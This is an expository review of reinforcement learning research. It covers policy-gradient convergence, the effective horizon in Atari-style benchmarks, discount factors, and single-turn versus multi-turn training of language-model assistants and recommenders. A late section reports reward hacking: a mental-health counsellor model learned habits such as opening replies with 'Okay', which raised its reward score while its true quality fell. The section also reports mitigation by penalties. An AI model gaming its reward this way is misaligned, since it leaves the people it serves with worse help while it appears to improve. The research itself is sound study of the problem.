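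Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient with separate scores for each state reaches the optimum in the limit, provided that training has some probability of starting in every state. They gave no rate and conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that it can be even slower. The number of updates can grow like the number of states raised to a power that is exponential in the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This can happen even with exact gradients, a benign starting policy and good coverage.

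The left/right game suggests how delays can build up. While the learner still tends to go left after a right, going right first looks like a mistake, so its probability falls. By the time the learner has corrected the second choice, going right first may have become so rare that its score hardly changes. In a longer task, the learner may likewise have to correct later choices before earlier ones.

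One remedy is to add a penalty that goes to infinity as any action's probability approaches zero. With this penalty, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound similar to the one for separate probabilities. Another remedy is the natural policy gradient, which rescales the update to remove the factors N(s) and π(a|s), so each action's score changes in proportion to its advantage. In the single-choice example, with the same step size, the learner then needs 7 updates from a starting probability of 0.1% and 14 from one in a million.

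With exact advantages, the natural policy gradient gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/[(1 − γ)²ε] updates, regardless of the number of states. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates. But a learner that must estimate advantages from experience has almost no data on an action it tries one time in a million. For policies with limited parameters, Agarwal and colleagues' bound again includes D, multiplied by the error in approximating the values.

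### Large neural networks

A large network, like the learner with a single p, shares its parameters across all situations, but it is far more flexible. Bhandari and Russo expect expressive networks to be approximately closed under policy improvement. They prove that if the best one-step improvement within the class is always within ε of the best possible, any stationary point loses at most κε/(1 − γ) per step on average, where κ measures coverage and is at most D. With κ = 20, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 per step, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also requires that the one-step problem have no bad stationary points, which nobody has established for deep networks in general.

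Stronger results exist for simpler networks. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that the natural policy gradient reaches a globally optimal policy at a rate of 1/√T for very wide two-layer networks. The paper assumes that only one layer is trained, that samples are independent, and that the network estimating Q-values has the same architecture and random initial parameters as the policy network. The ordinary policy gradient reaches a stationary point, which is globally optimal under further conditions on what the networks can represent. These results don't apply directly to modern language models, which have many more layers and are trained differently.

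Language models also break the other conditions or only partly meet them. They choose each token with a softmax, so unlikely tokens are slow to become likely. Prompts act as start states, but the model reaches the middle of a response only by writing the beginning. Every continuation has some positive probability, so the model is never stuck exactly as the left/right learner is, but a good solution that begins with several unlikely steps may be so rare that training never samples it. The irreducibility result doesn't help within a response, because the text only gets longer, so the model cannot return to an earlier state.

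Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. It also explains that GRPO limits how far one update can usefully change a response's probability, so its search is deliberately local. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight responses, all eight fail about 92% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that problem, because all the rewards are equal. Pretraining probably helps a great deal, because it gives many useful responses a reasonable probability before reinforcement learning begins.

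According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), which studies training with such checkable rewards, the classical guarantees are hard to extend to language models because success-or-failure signals carry limited information. Earlier theoretical work on this kind of training mostly proved that the gradient becomes small. Without gradient dominance, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy. For example, the left/right learner with a shared probability has zero gradient at p = 2/3, where its return is lowest.

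Long training runs also risk "entropy collapse", in which the model's choices become nearly deterministic and it stops trying alternatives. *Scaling Up RL* counters this by penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy and periodically resetting that reference, and reports stable training over long periods with this combination. The penalty only loosely resembles Agarwal and colleagues' remedy, because it keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself and does not keep every action reasonably likely. A response that was very unlikely under the reference model can therefore remain so.

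## How far ahead must game-playing agents look?

In the worst case, a learner has to try a huge number of action sequences before it finds a good one. If a game has 3 actions and 50 steps, and only one sequence earns a reward, any algorithm may need around 10²⁵ steps of play. The first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, have as many possible sequences, yet two standard algorithms learn to play those steps perfectly in under 1.5 million steps of play.

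Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, investigated why such games are so much easier than the worst case. They built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments without randomness: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a grid. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. For each environment, a program visited every reachable state and recorded the reward and next state for every action. From these tables, they could calculate exact Q-values and tell whether a policy was optimal, which is normally impossible in games of this size.

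They then trained two algorithms on each environment for 5 million steps. PPO is a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

### Assuming random play

A random policy chooses every action with equal probability. In 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds, always taking the action with the highest Q-value under this policy is optimal. PPO also did much better in these environments:

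| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's Q-function? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of the others. In most of these games, one round of policy iteration from a random policy was enough.

This greedy choice differs from setting γ = 0 because the Q-values count every later reward in full, although they are computed as if the agent played at random from the next step on. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while action B gives no reward and leads to two buttons, one of which gives 3. A random player gets 1.5 on average after B, so the greedy choice is B, whereas an agent with γ = 0 picks A. If there are four buttons and still only one gives a reward, the average falls to 0.75 and the greedy choice is A, which is wrong. Assuming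 random play does little harm when many continuations are good, but it can lead to the wrong action when only a precise follow-up works.

Looking only a short way ahead does no harm in navigation, for example. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that in a corridor of five cells with one goal, cells closer to the goal have higher values under the random policy. An agent that moves towards higher values therefore moves towards the goal.

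Laidlaw and colleagues found the pattern by experiment. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) later proved that choosing the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy is always optimal in deterministic, tree-shaped problems that end in either success or failure, such as a language model's attempt at a maths problem. An action's Q-value is above zero exactly when success is still possible after taking it, so if success is possible, the highest-valued action keeps it possible. But the proof assumes exact Q-values. If random play succeeds once in a billion attempts, an agent that learns from experience will usually see only failures.

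### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measured how much random play an agent needs before it can tell which action is best. Their algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), settles the actions of an episode one at a time:

- It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions.
- After each sequence, it plays at random to the end of the episode. It does this m times per sequence and averages the total rewards.
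- It permanently fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then moves on to the next step.

In the four-button example, GORP with k = 1 and plenty of random play picks A. With k = 2 it tries each button after B, finds the reward of 3 and picks B.

With b actions and T steps, there are bᵏ sequences to try at each step, so GORP plays T² · bᵏ · m steps in total. This equals T² · b^H if

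H = k + log_b(m).

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. If a game has three actions and GORP needs k = 1 and m = 9, then H = 1 + 2 = 3, because playing nine random episodes per action takes as much work as searching two more steps ahead.

H measures how hard the search is, and the search can be easy even if the rewards are far away. If only one complete sequence of actions earns anything, H is about T, and GORP is no better than the worst case. If every correct action earns 1 and wrong actions earn nothing, H is small and hardly grows with T. H is just as small if all these points are given at the end, because GORP uses only total rewards.

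Laidlaw and colleagues calculated that H is at most 10.2 for the opening of Freeway, which corresponds to about 184 million steps. This is far below 10²⁵ but still over a hundred times more than PPO and DQN needed.

Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon predicted PPO's training time (rank correlation 0.81) about as well as DQN's training time did (0.77). The effective horizon's estimates were typically off by a factor of 31. Estimates from an older measure, the effective planning window, which ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps, were typically off by a factor of about 110,000. This suggests that learning in these games often depends on distant rewards even when it requires little planning.

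The effective horizon also predicted correctly in 86% of environments whether each algorithm would succeed. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. But the researchers chose the cut-off that best fitted the results, so accuracy on new games might be lower. The effective horizon was weaker at predicting how much reward shaping would speed up training, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The older measure did better for DQN, at 0.70.

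### Games with an element of chance

GORP memorises a fixed list of actions, which doesn't work if the same actions can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the BRIDGE games unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action. In more than half of the new versions, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. The original study required exact optimality, so the two proportions aren't directly comparable.

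The researchers also introduced SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. The network learns from random play to predict the return after each action, and what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. To look further ahead, SQIRL retrains the network for up to four more rounds, each time assuming that the agent will choose the best action for one more step before playing at random.

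SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 games, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those that both failed to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned k and m separately for each game, so they present SQIRL as a way to understand the standard algorithms rather than a practical replacement. The results are good evidence that shallow planning is enough for many of these games, but PPO and DQN solved some that SQIRL did not.

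These results may not carry over to tasks outside games. People design games for players to learn, so many games award points for partial progress and forgive some mistakes, which also makes random play informative. Researchers probably also prefer benchmarks on which their algorithms make some progress. Random play is much less informative for a task such as writing a working program, because it would almost never produce one. A pre-trained starting policy can help, and the original study extends the effective horizon to such policies by letting GORP follow them instead of playing at random.

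The rewards in these games are also mostly well specified, so a high score is usually what the designer wanted. BRIDGE therefore tests only whether agents can earn a high return.

### Why a shorter horizon can help when data are scarce

An agent that learns from limited data can do better by looking less far ahead than the task requires, because small errors add up as it looks further ahead.

Suppose a worker chooses between two jobs that pay the same monthly wage forever. Job A also pays a signing bonus of 0.5, so it is better. The worker estimates the wages from only a few reports and overestimates job B's by 0.01 a month. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the future months are together worth 99 times the monthly wage, so the error adds 0.99 to job B's estimated value. This exceeds the bonus, and the worker wrongly takes job B. At γ = 0.9 the multiple is only 9, so the error adds 0.09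 and the worker correctly takes job A.

Looking less far ahead also has a cost, since the worker may turn down a job that really does pay more.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed this trade-off for agents that estimate a model of their environment from data and then plan as if the model were correct. The task has a true discount factor γₑ, but the planner may use a lower one, γ. Part of the resulting loss is bias from underweighting later rewards, which would remain even with a perfect model. The rest is variance from errors in the model, which shrinks as the agent collects more data.

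The researchers compare the variance to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal at a discount factor of γ = 0, whatever the agent believes about how states change. At higher discount factors, more policies can be optimal, depending on those beliefs, so a planner with little data has more ways to choose the wrong one.

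If rewards lie between 0 and R, the bias is at most

(γₑ − γ)R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] = R/(1 − γₑ) − R/(1 − γ).

This bound is weak when the true discount factor is 0.99. With R = 1, the highest possible return is 100, and the limit on the loss is 99 for γ = 0, 90 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.98. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the planner would need a discount factor of at least 0.989.

The bound is weak because a short-sighted planner can lose nearly that much on some tasks. Suppose plan X gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, while plan Y gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. A planner with γ = 0.9 values X at 5.2 and Y at 4.8, so it picks X. At γ = 0.99, X is worth 6.8 and Y is worth 93.2, so the planner loses 86 of the 90 that the bound allows.

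The bound on the variance is also too loose to help a designer choose γ. For a task with 10 states and 2 actions, a designer planning at γ = 0.99 would need about 270,000 samples of every action in every state to bring the bound below 100 with 95% confidence. The theory therefore explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but designers have to find that horizon by experiment.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. On average, the best discount factor for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. They also tested UCT, a search method that plans by simulating many possible futures, on a puzzle called RockSample. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with more simulations.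 Designers can choose the discount factor by testing each candidate on held-out data. In the random tasks, this method came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size.

### What a lower discount factor does to the estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that lowering the discount factor γ works partly by keeping value estimates small. They studied temporal-difference learning, which updates value estimates one step at a time, as Q-learning does. Lowering γ produces exactly the same updates as keeping the original γ and penalising the square of each estimate, if the sizes of the rewards and updates are adjusted to match.

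In small grid worlds, the lower discount factor helped most when data were scarce and covered the states evenly. An ordinary penalty on large parameters worked about as well, so a designer may be able to get the same benefit without shortening the horizon.

Later work found a flaw in using the discount factor this way. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) proved that lowering the discount factor leads to the same policy as mixing the estimated probabilities of the next state with a single distribution shared by all states and actions. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 is like adding one invented observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 1,000 real observations gets 100 invented ones and an action with 10 gets only one, although the second estimate needs much more correction. They found that this performs poorly when some actions have much more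 data than others, and that adding the same number of invented observations to each action worked better. Agents that collect their own data may often have this problem, because they tend to repeat actions that already look good.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) also improves the limit on the bias by taking into account how much actions affect the next state. If the choice of action shifts at most 1% of the probability between next states, and the best and worst states differ in value by 1 at γ = 0.9, the limit is about 4.5 instead of 90. But in a deterministic game an action can change the next state completely, so the limit can still be as high as 90. The results also suggest that a shorter horizon may help when the agent cannot see the full state.

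Lefebvre and Durand measure the horizon a task needs by the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. This measure can differ greatly from the effective horizon, though they describe the two ideas as close. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 3 after a hundred steps, the Blackwell discount factor corresponds to a horizon of 91 steps, but the effective horizon is 1 because GORP needs to try each action only once.

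Recent experiments still find that the best horizon depends on the task and the quality of the agent's estimates. In a simulated foraging task, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the best discount factor rose from 0.938 to 0.969 as rewards became more spread out, which doubled the horizon from about 16 to 32 steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that higher discount factors made it easier to plan far ahead but made training less stable. Agents that plan with a learned model face a similar trade-off, because the model's errors build up with each predicted step. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps, and extending the planning horizon from the default of 6 steps to 20 reduced the return in three of them by 9% to 86%.

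## What happens when assistants and recommenders are rewarded one interaction at a time?

Developers usually train AI assistants on one reply at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to make a language model helpful, people read a prompt with two possible responses and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts people's choices:

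P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The language model learns to write replies that score highly. The prompt may contain a long conversation, but the score covers only the next reply, not anything that happens afterwards. Each turn is therefore a separate contextual bandit problem, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0 between turns.

An assistant's reply affects what the user does next, unlike a choice in a true contextual bandit, which has no effect on later contexts. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Portland, and 60% of such users mean the city in Oregon while the rest mean the one in Maine. If the assistant guesses Oregon, it gets a reward of 1 if it is right; otherwise the user gives up and it gets nothing. If it asks which city, it gets nothing now and 1 at the next turn. With a discount factor of γ, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth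 γ, so an assistant with γ = 0 guesses, while one with γ above 0.6 asks.

### What a rater can't see

A score for a single reply can still reflect later turns if the raters think ahead and prefer a good question to a hasty answer. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is very hard. A rater who sees only the assistant's question doesn't know how the user would respond or what the assistant would do with the answer. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake until the rest of the negotiation shows that it raised the final price.

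They therefore collect preferences between whole conversations. In their method, a reply's Q-value is essentially the probability that the finished conversation would be preferred to one from a comparison policy. They prove a version of the performance difference lemma for these Q-values, so a model can improve whole conversations by improving one reply at a time.

To test the method, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model guides a simulated student through a random topic. Preferences between conversations followed written principles for effective learning. Their multi-turn methods did significantly better than the single-turn baselines. They trained a version of T5, which is small and old by current standards, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

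Tutoring is a natural test case because the reply that looks most helpful can get in the way of learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) notes that standard RLHF penalises an assistant for withholding information, while a tutor who holds back the answer early on may help the student learn more. The tutor in the paper is instead trained with a reward for the whole conversation. The student is a separate language model that makes real mistakes, because models that only pretend to be confused tend to learn unnaturally well.

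Many evaluations can't detect this kind of problem. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, distinguishes static tests from interactive ones. In a static test, the later user messages are the same whatever the model replies. The survey classifies most benchmarks in the family of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as static. An assistant gains nothing in such a test by asking which Portland the user means, because the next message won't contain the answer.

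### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep the one-reply-at-a-time format but change the score. After the model writes a reply, a second language model plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward(reply) = E[score of the whole conversation, given everything up to and including this reply].

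This far-sighted reward uses simulated users to estimate the Q-value of the reply. The conversation score combines how well the final result matches the user's hidden goal, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of qualities such as interactivity.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on document writing, programming and difficult maths problems. In the writing task, the simulated user wanted a document resembling a particular published article. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions, and the version trained with online DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

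| Measure | Original model | With instructions to ask | Trained on far-sighted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct final answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Document: interactivity (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity (out of 100) | 22 | 34 | 52 |
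| Maths: interactivity (out of 100) | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The 4-point gain, in maths, amounts to eight problems in a set of 200. Interactivity improved much more, but it was part of the training reward.

Neither baseline in the table had single-turn training on these tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. A smaller document-editing experiment does, because Wu and colleagues changed only the reward. They compared three rewards for the immediate reply with far-sighted rewards calculated by simulating one, two or three further turns. The far-sighted rewards led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity, and simulating more turns generally helped.

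Wu and colleagues also asked 201 online workers to write documents with an anonymous assistant. Those who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time. These results are better evidence of the assistant's usefulness than the simulated conversations were, but they still don't separate the effect of a longer horizon from the other effects of training.

### Real conversations or simulated futures

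A far-sighted reward can be no better than the simulated users it relies on. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn training using the same judges, scoring rules and learning algorithm. The single-turn version's one advantage is that every training prompt comes from a real conversation between a person and a language model. In the multi-turn version, at most the first message comes from a real person, and a simulator writes the rest.

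Of the assistants trained over multiple turns, only the one that trained with a sufficiently human-like simulator consistently matched or beat the single-turn version. The planners in the previous section that had inaccurate models also did better with a shorter horizon. A developer who has real transcripts but a poor simulator may therefore get a better assistant from the myopic objective. *Iterative Policy Optimization*, the negotiation method described earlier, avoids part of this problem by learning from how recorded conversations ended.

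### Repeating a wrong answer

Single-turn training can also leave a model unprepared for a second attempt. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models several attempts at each problem and, after each wrong answer, told them only to try again. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of distinct answers fell from 38.0% before single-turn reinforcement learning to 15.4% after it. The share fell less in other models, from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion parameters and from 57.6% to 51.7% in one with 7 billion. These figures do not measure accuracy.

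Liu and colleagues also trained their own model and looked at the problems it failed five times in a row. In about 70% of these, it gave the same answer all five times.

Their explanation is that training on single attempts concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If a model ignores the feedback and draws each answer from the same distribution q, the probability that two attempts match is

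Σ q(y)² ≥ e^(−entropy of q).

A model whose answers have lower entropy, meaning they vary less, repeats itself more often. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, it will give the same answer twice in 82% of pairs.

If a model gets only one attempt, it should concentrate on the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose three possible answers have a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of being correct. With three attempts, a model that repeats the first answer still succeeds 40% of the time, while one that tries each answer once succeeds 90% of the time.

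However, working down the list is also a greedy strategy, because at each attempt the model gives the answer most likely to be right, given which answers have already failed. Rewarding only the current attempt would be enough to teach this, as long as some training examples began after a failed attempt. The problem in this example is therefore poor coverage, as with the left/right learner that never visited the state where it needed to improve.

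Liu and colleagues changed both things at once. In their training method, Unary Feedback as Observation, the model gets up to five attempts at each maths problem, sees its earlier failures, and is rewarded for a correct answer at any attempt. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small open model, solved within five attempts.

| Test | Before training | Single-turn training | Five-turn training |
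|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems like those in training | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| TheoremQA (university-level theorems) | 28.3% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.6% | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |

Single-turn training still made the model much better at maths, even with five attempts allowed, so the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. But it made the model worse at general knowledge, while five-turn training made it better. In a larger version with 7 billion parameters, both kinds of training lowered the GPQA score, from 62.5% to 50.8% with single-turn training and to 56.9% with five-turn training. Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and don't claim that the results extend to larger ones.

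*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that multi-turn training mainly improved agents' ability to carry out long tasks and recover from errors. Their individual actions were not consistently better, and their advantage over the original model could shrink or even reverse when they had fewer turns.

### When a bad turn does little lasting harm

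An assistant trained with a myopic reward can learn to recover from errors in some tasks, such as writing code over several turns. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), the model writes a complete program, sees its results on public tests, and writes another complete program if the program fails. The reward is 1 if the program also passes a hidden set of tests.

*COBALT* (2026), which trains a model on single turns from recorded coding attempts, relies on a property called one-step recoverability. Its formal definition says that one wrong action, followed by optimal behaviour, costs at most 1. For code, the paper adopts a more specific claim from earlier work, that the optimal policy's advantage is

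A∗(s, a) = R(s, a) − max R(s, a′),

where the maximum is over all programs a′ the model could write at that turn. In other words, a bad program loses the reward for its own turn and nothing else, because the model can still write a correct one next time. A myopic objective is therefore enough, as it was for the bakery that threw away its unsold bread.

The formula describes an optimal policy, which could always write a correct program at the next turn. For an actual model, a bad attempt may do more harm than the formula implies, because it stays in the conversation and can mislead later attempts. In other tasks, even an optimal policy can't recover from a bad turn. For example, a tutor who gives away the answer can't take it back later.

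### Chaining short problems together

Long training problems with reliable answers are expensive to produce, so Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested whether a model could learn long reasoning from only short problems, which are plentiful. They linked primary-school maths questions so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, the answer to the first question is a babysitter's earnings, which set the price of a wallet in the second. The model earned a reward only if its final answer was correct.

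They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this curriculum with other ways of using the same amount of computation. The table shows accuracy on new chains of each length.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
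| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems barely helped with longer chains. The model solved 86.8% of single problems, so it would have solved about 75% of pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved only 37%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which single problems don't teach. The short problems were enough as training data only after the researchers had combined them into long tasks.

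The curriculum also helped on harder problems that the researchers hadn't built from chains. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for strong school students, rose from 5.1% to 10.5% with the curriculum and to 6.9% with ordinary training on single problems. The exam has 30 questions, so the curriculum's gain amounts to fewer than two questions.

The paper also claims that the curriculum provides a training signal comparable to a reward for every step. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step chain right half of the time. It completes the whole chain about once in 1,000 attempts, so if only the final answer is rewarded, the reward is almost always 0. The number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The curriculum avoids this by adding a step only after the model has nearly mastered the earlier ones. To finish ten steps 90% of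 the time, the model has to get each one right about 99% of the time. The number of attempts per update then grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

Giving the model a reward of 1 after each step, as long as every step so far is correct, leads to the same growth rate. The model learns the early steps first because it rarely reaches the later ones, so it effectively follows its own curriculum.

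This equivalence is about how much data the model needs, in a simplified setting where each step has its own parameters and learning a new step rarely damages an earlier one. It doesn't show that a myopic objective works, because the per-step version adds up the rewards from all later steps, and the last stage of the curriculum rewards only a complete chain. But the model writes each chain as a single response, so all of this is single-turn training by the usual definition of a turn. Scoring a single response can teach long reasoning within that response, but it gives the model no practice in dealing with another person's replies.

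### Short-sighted choices without short-sighted training

A language model may also act myopically because of the way a developer uses it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, kept the model fixed, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and changed only how it chose its next step. The task was to answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts that always contained a path to the answer. They compared three methods:

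- A greedy agent took the step with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search kept several of the highest-scoring partial paths.
- Lookahead simulated what would follow each step before choosing.

The researchers also identified "myopic traps", steps that have a high immediate score but lead away from the answer. The greedy agent and beam search often took such a step first, while lookahead did so much less often. All three methods did equally well when the researchers forced the agent to take a correct first step, and all three failed when the forced step was a trap.

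Wang and colleagues prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad, but they do so by taking the step scores as given and then building an environment in which those scores are misleading. The proof doesn't apply to scores that accurately estimate long-term value. They also argue that better training would not remove the need for lookahead. Their experiments on traps don't compare training objectives, though, so the results don't show that single-turn training causes these mistakes or that multi-turn training would prevent them.

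### Clicks now and visits later

Recommenders have the same problem on a longer timescale. A video service learns within seconds whether a user clicks, but it may take a month to learn whether the user renews a subscription. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) splits the learning between two levels. The lower level uses plentiful short-term feedback to learn how to rank videos or write replies. The upper level uses the rare long-term feedback to choose among a few adjustments to the lower level, such as promoting one type of video to a certain type of user.

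The upper level has much less to learn than a system that starts from nothing. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, the system learned 49 from short-term data, so it needed about 98% less long-term data. Each level is still a contextual bandit, so the method resembles Sobel's rewritten one-period problems. It corrects the short-term objective and then optimises it myopically.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the method in three simulations:

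- **Conversation.** A language model played users such as a child or an expert for five turns. Training on the score for each turn produced some harmful replies, which were acceptable as individual answers but lowered satisfaction with the whole conversation.
- **Restaurant advice.** An assistant suggested cuisines to simulated users who wanted variety as well as relevance. Always giving the most relevant suggestion scored best in the short term but led to fewer return visits.
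- **Video ranking.** The researchers used data from a real short-video service, with 7,829 users for training and 1,174 for testing. The policy that maximised clicks had a low return rate. The two-level policy had a much higher one and lost some clicks.

In all three simulations, the long-term reward was either a formula or a language model's judgement. In the video test, the researchers made return visits depend on preferences that clicks didn't reveal, so maximising clicks was bound to miss some of what brought users back. The simulations show that the method can correct a conflict between immediate and long-term reward, but not how common or severe it is in real services. Rastogi and colleagues list the lack of public data with both short-term and long-term feedback as a limitation.

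When Google shows more search ads, its revenue rises immediately, but people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured this by showing randomly chosen groups of users different ads for a period and then showing every group the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned. The quality of the ads people had seen affected how willing they were to click on later ones. Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

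### A longer conversation with the same flawed score

A longer horizon can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to patients as a mental health counsellor, using rewards from a model of psychologists' preferences. They also used MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, to check whether the replies were really improving.

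With single-turn training, the reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The model had learned habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Many replies also contained several questions or ended by offering the patient two options.

Multi-turn training gave much the same result, although there was some reason to hope it would help. The reward model would have the counsellor's earlier replies as input, so it might give the fifth "Okay" in a row a lower score. Baldo and colleagues had the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded it with the average score. MindEval scores rose at first and then fell while the reward continued to rise, and the model developed some of the same habits.

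The reward model still scored each reply separately, and the average combined four of these scores. The experiment therefore doesn't test a reward for how the whole conversation turned out, such as whether the patient improved. A habit that raises the score of every reply also raises the average, so the longer horizon didn't discourage it. In the terms of Farquhar and colleagues, this is single-step reward hacking, since each "Okay" earns its reward immediately.

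Adding penalties to the reward worked better. Another language model regularly read a sample of replies, identified habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and added penalties for them. With single-turn training, this raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80, and it also kept scores high in the multi-turn version. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the bad habits did not solve the problem, because the counsellor learned mostly different ones that the reward model still scored highly.

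## Does training on single steps produce a system that ignores the future?

Language models are first trained on next-token prediction, where each step is much shorter than a reply. The model reads part of an existing text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training algorithm scores only the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective is myopic because no prediction is scored on how well later ones turn out. Yet some models trained on it prepare for a word well before they reach it.

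### From single tokens to whole texts

The loss for a token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

The log loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, because the text's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A model that gives every next token its true probability therefore gives every whole text its true probability too. If it writes by sampling tokens from those probabilities, it produces each text as often as the text occurs in the source.

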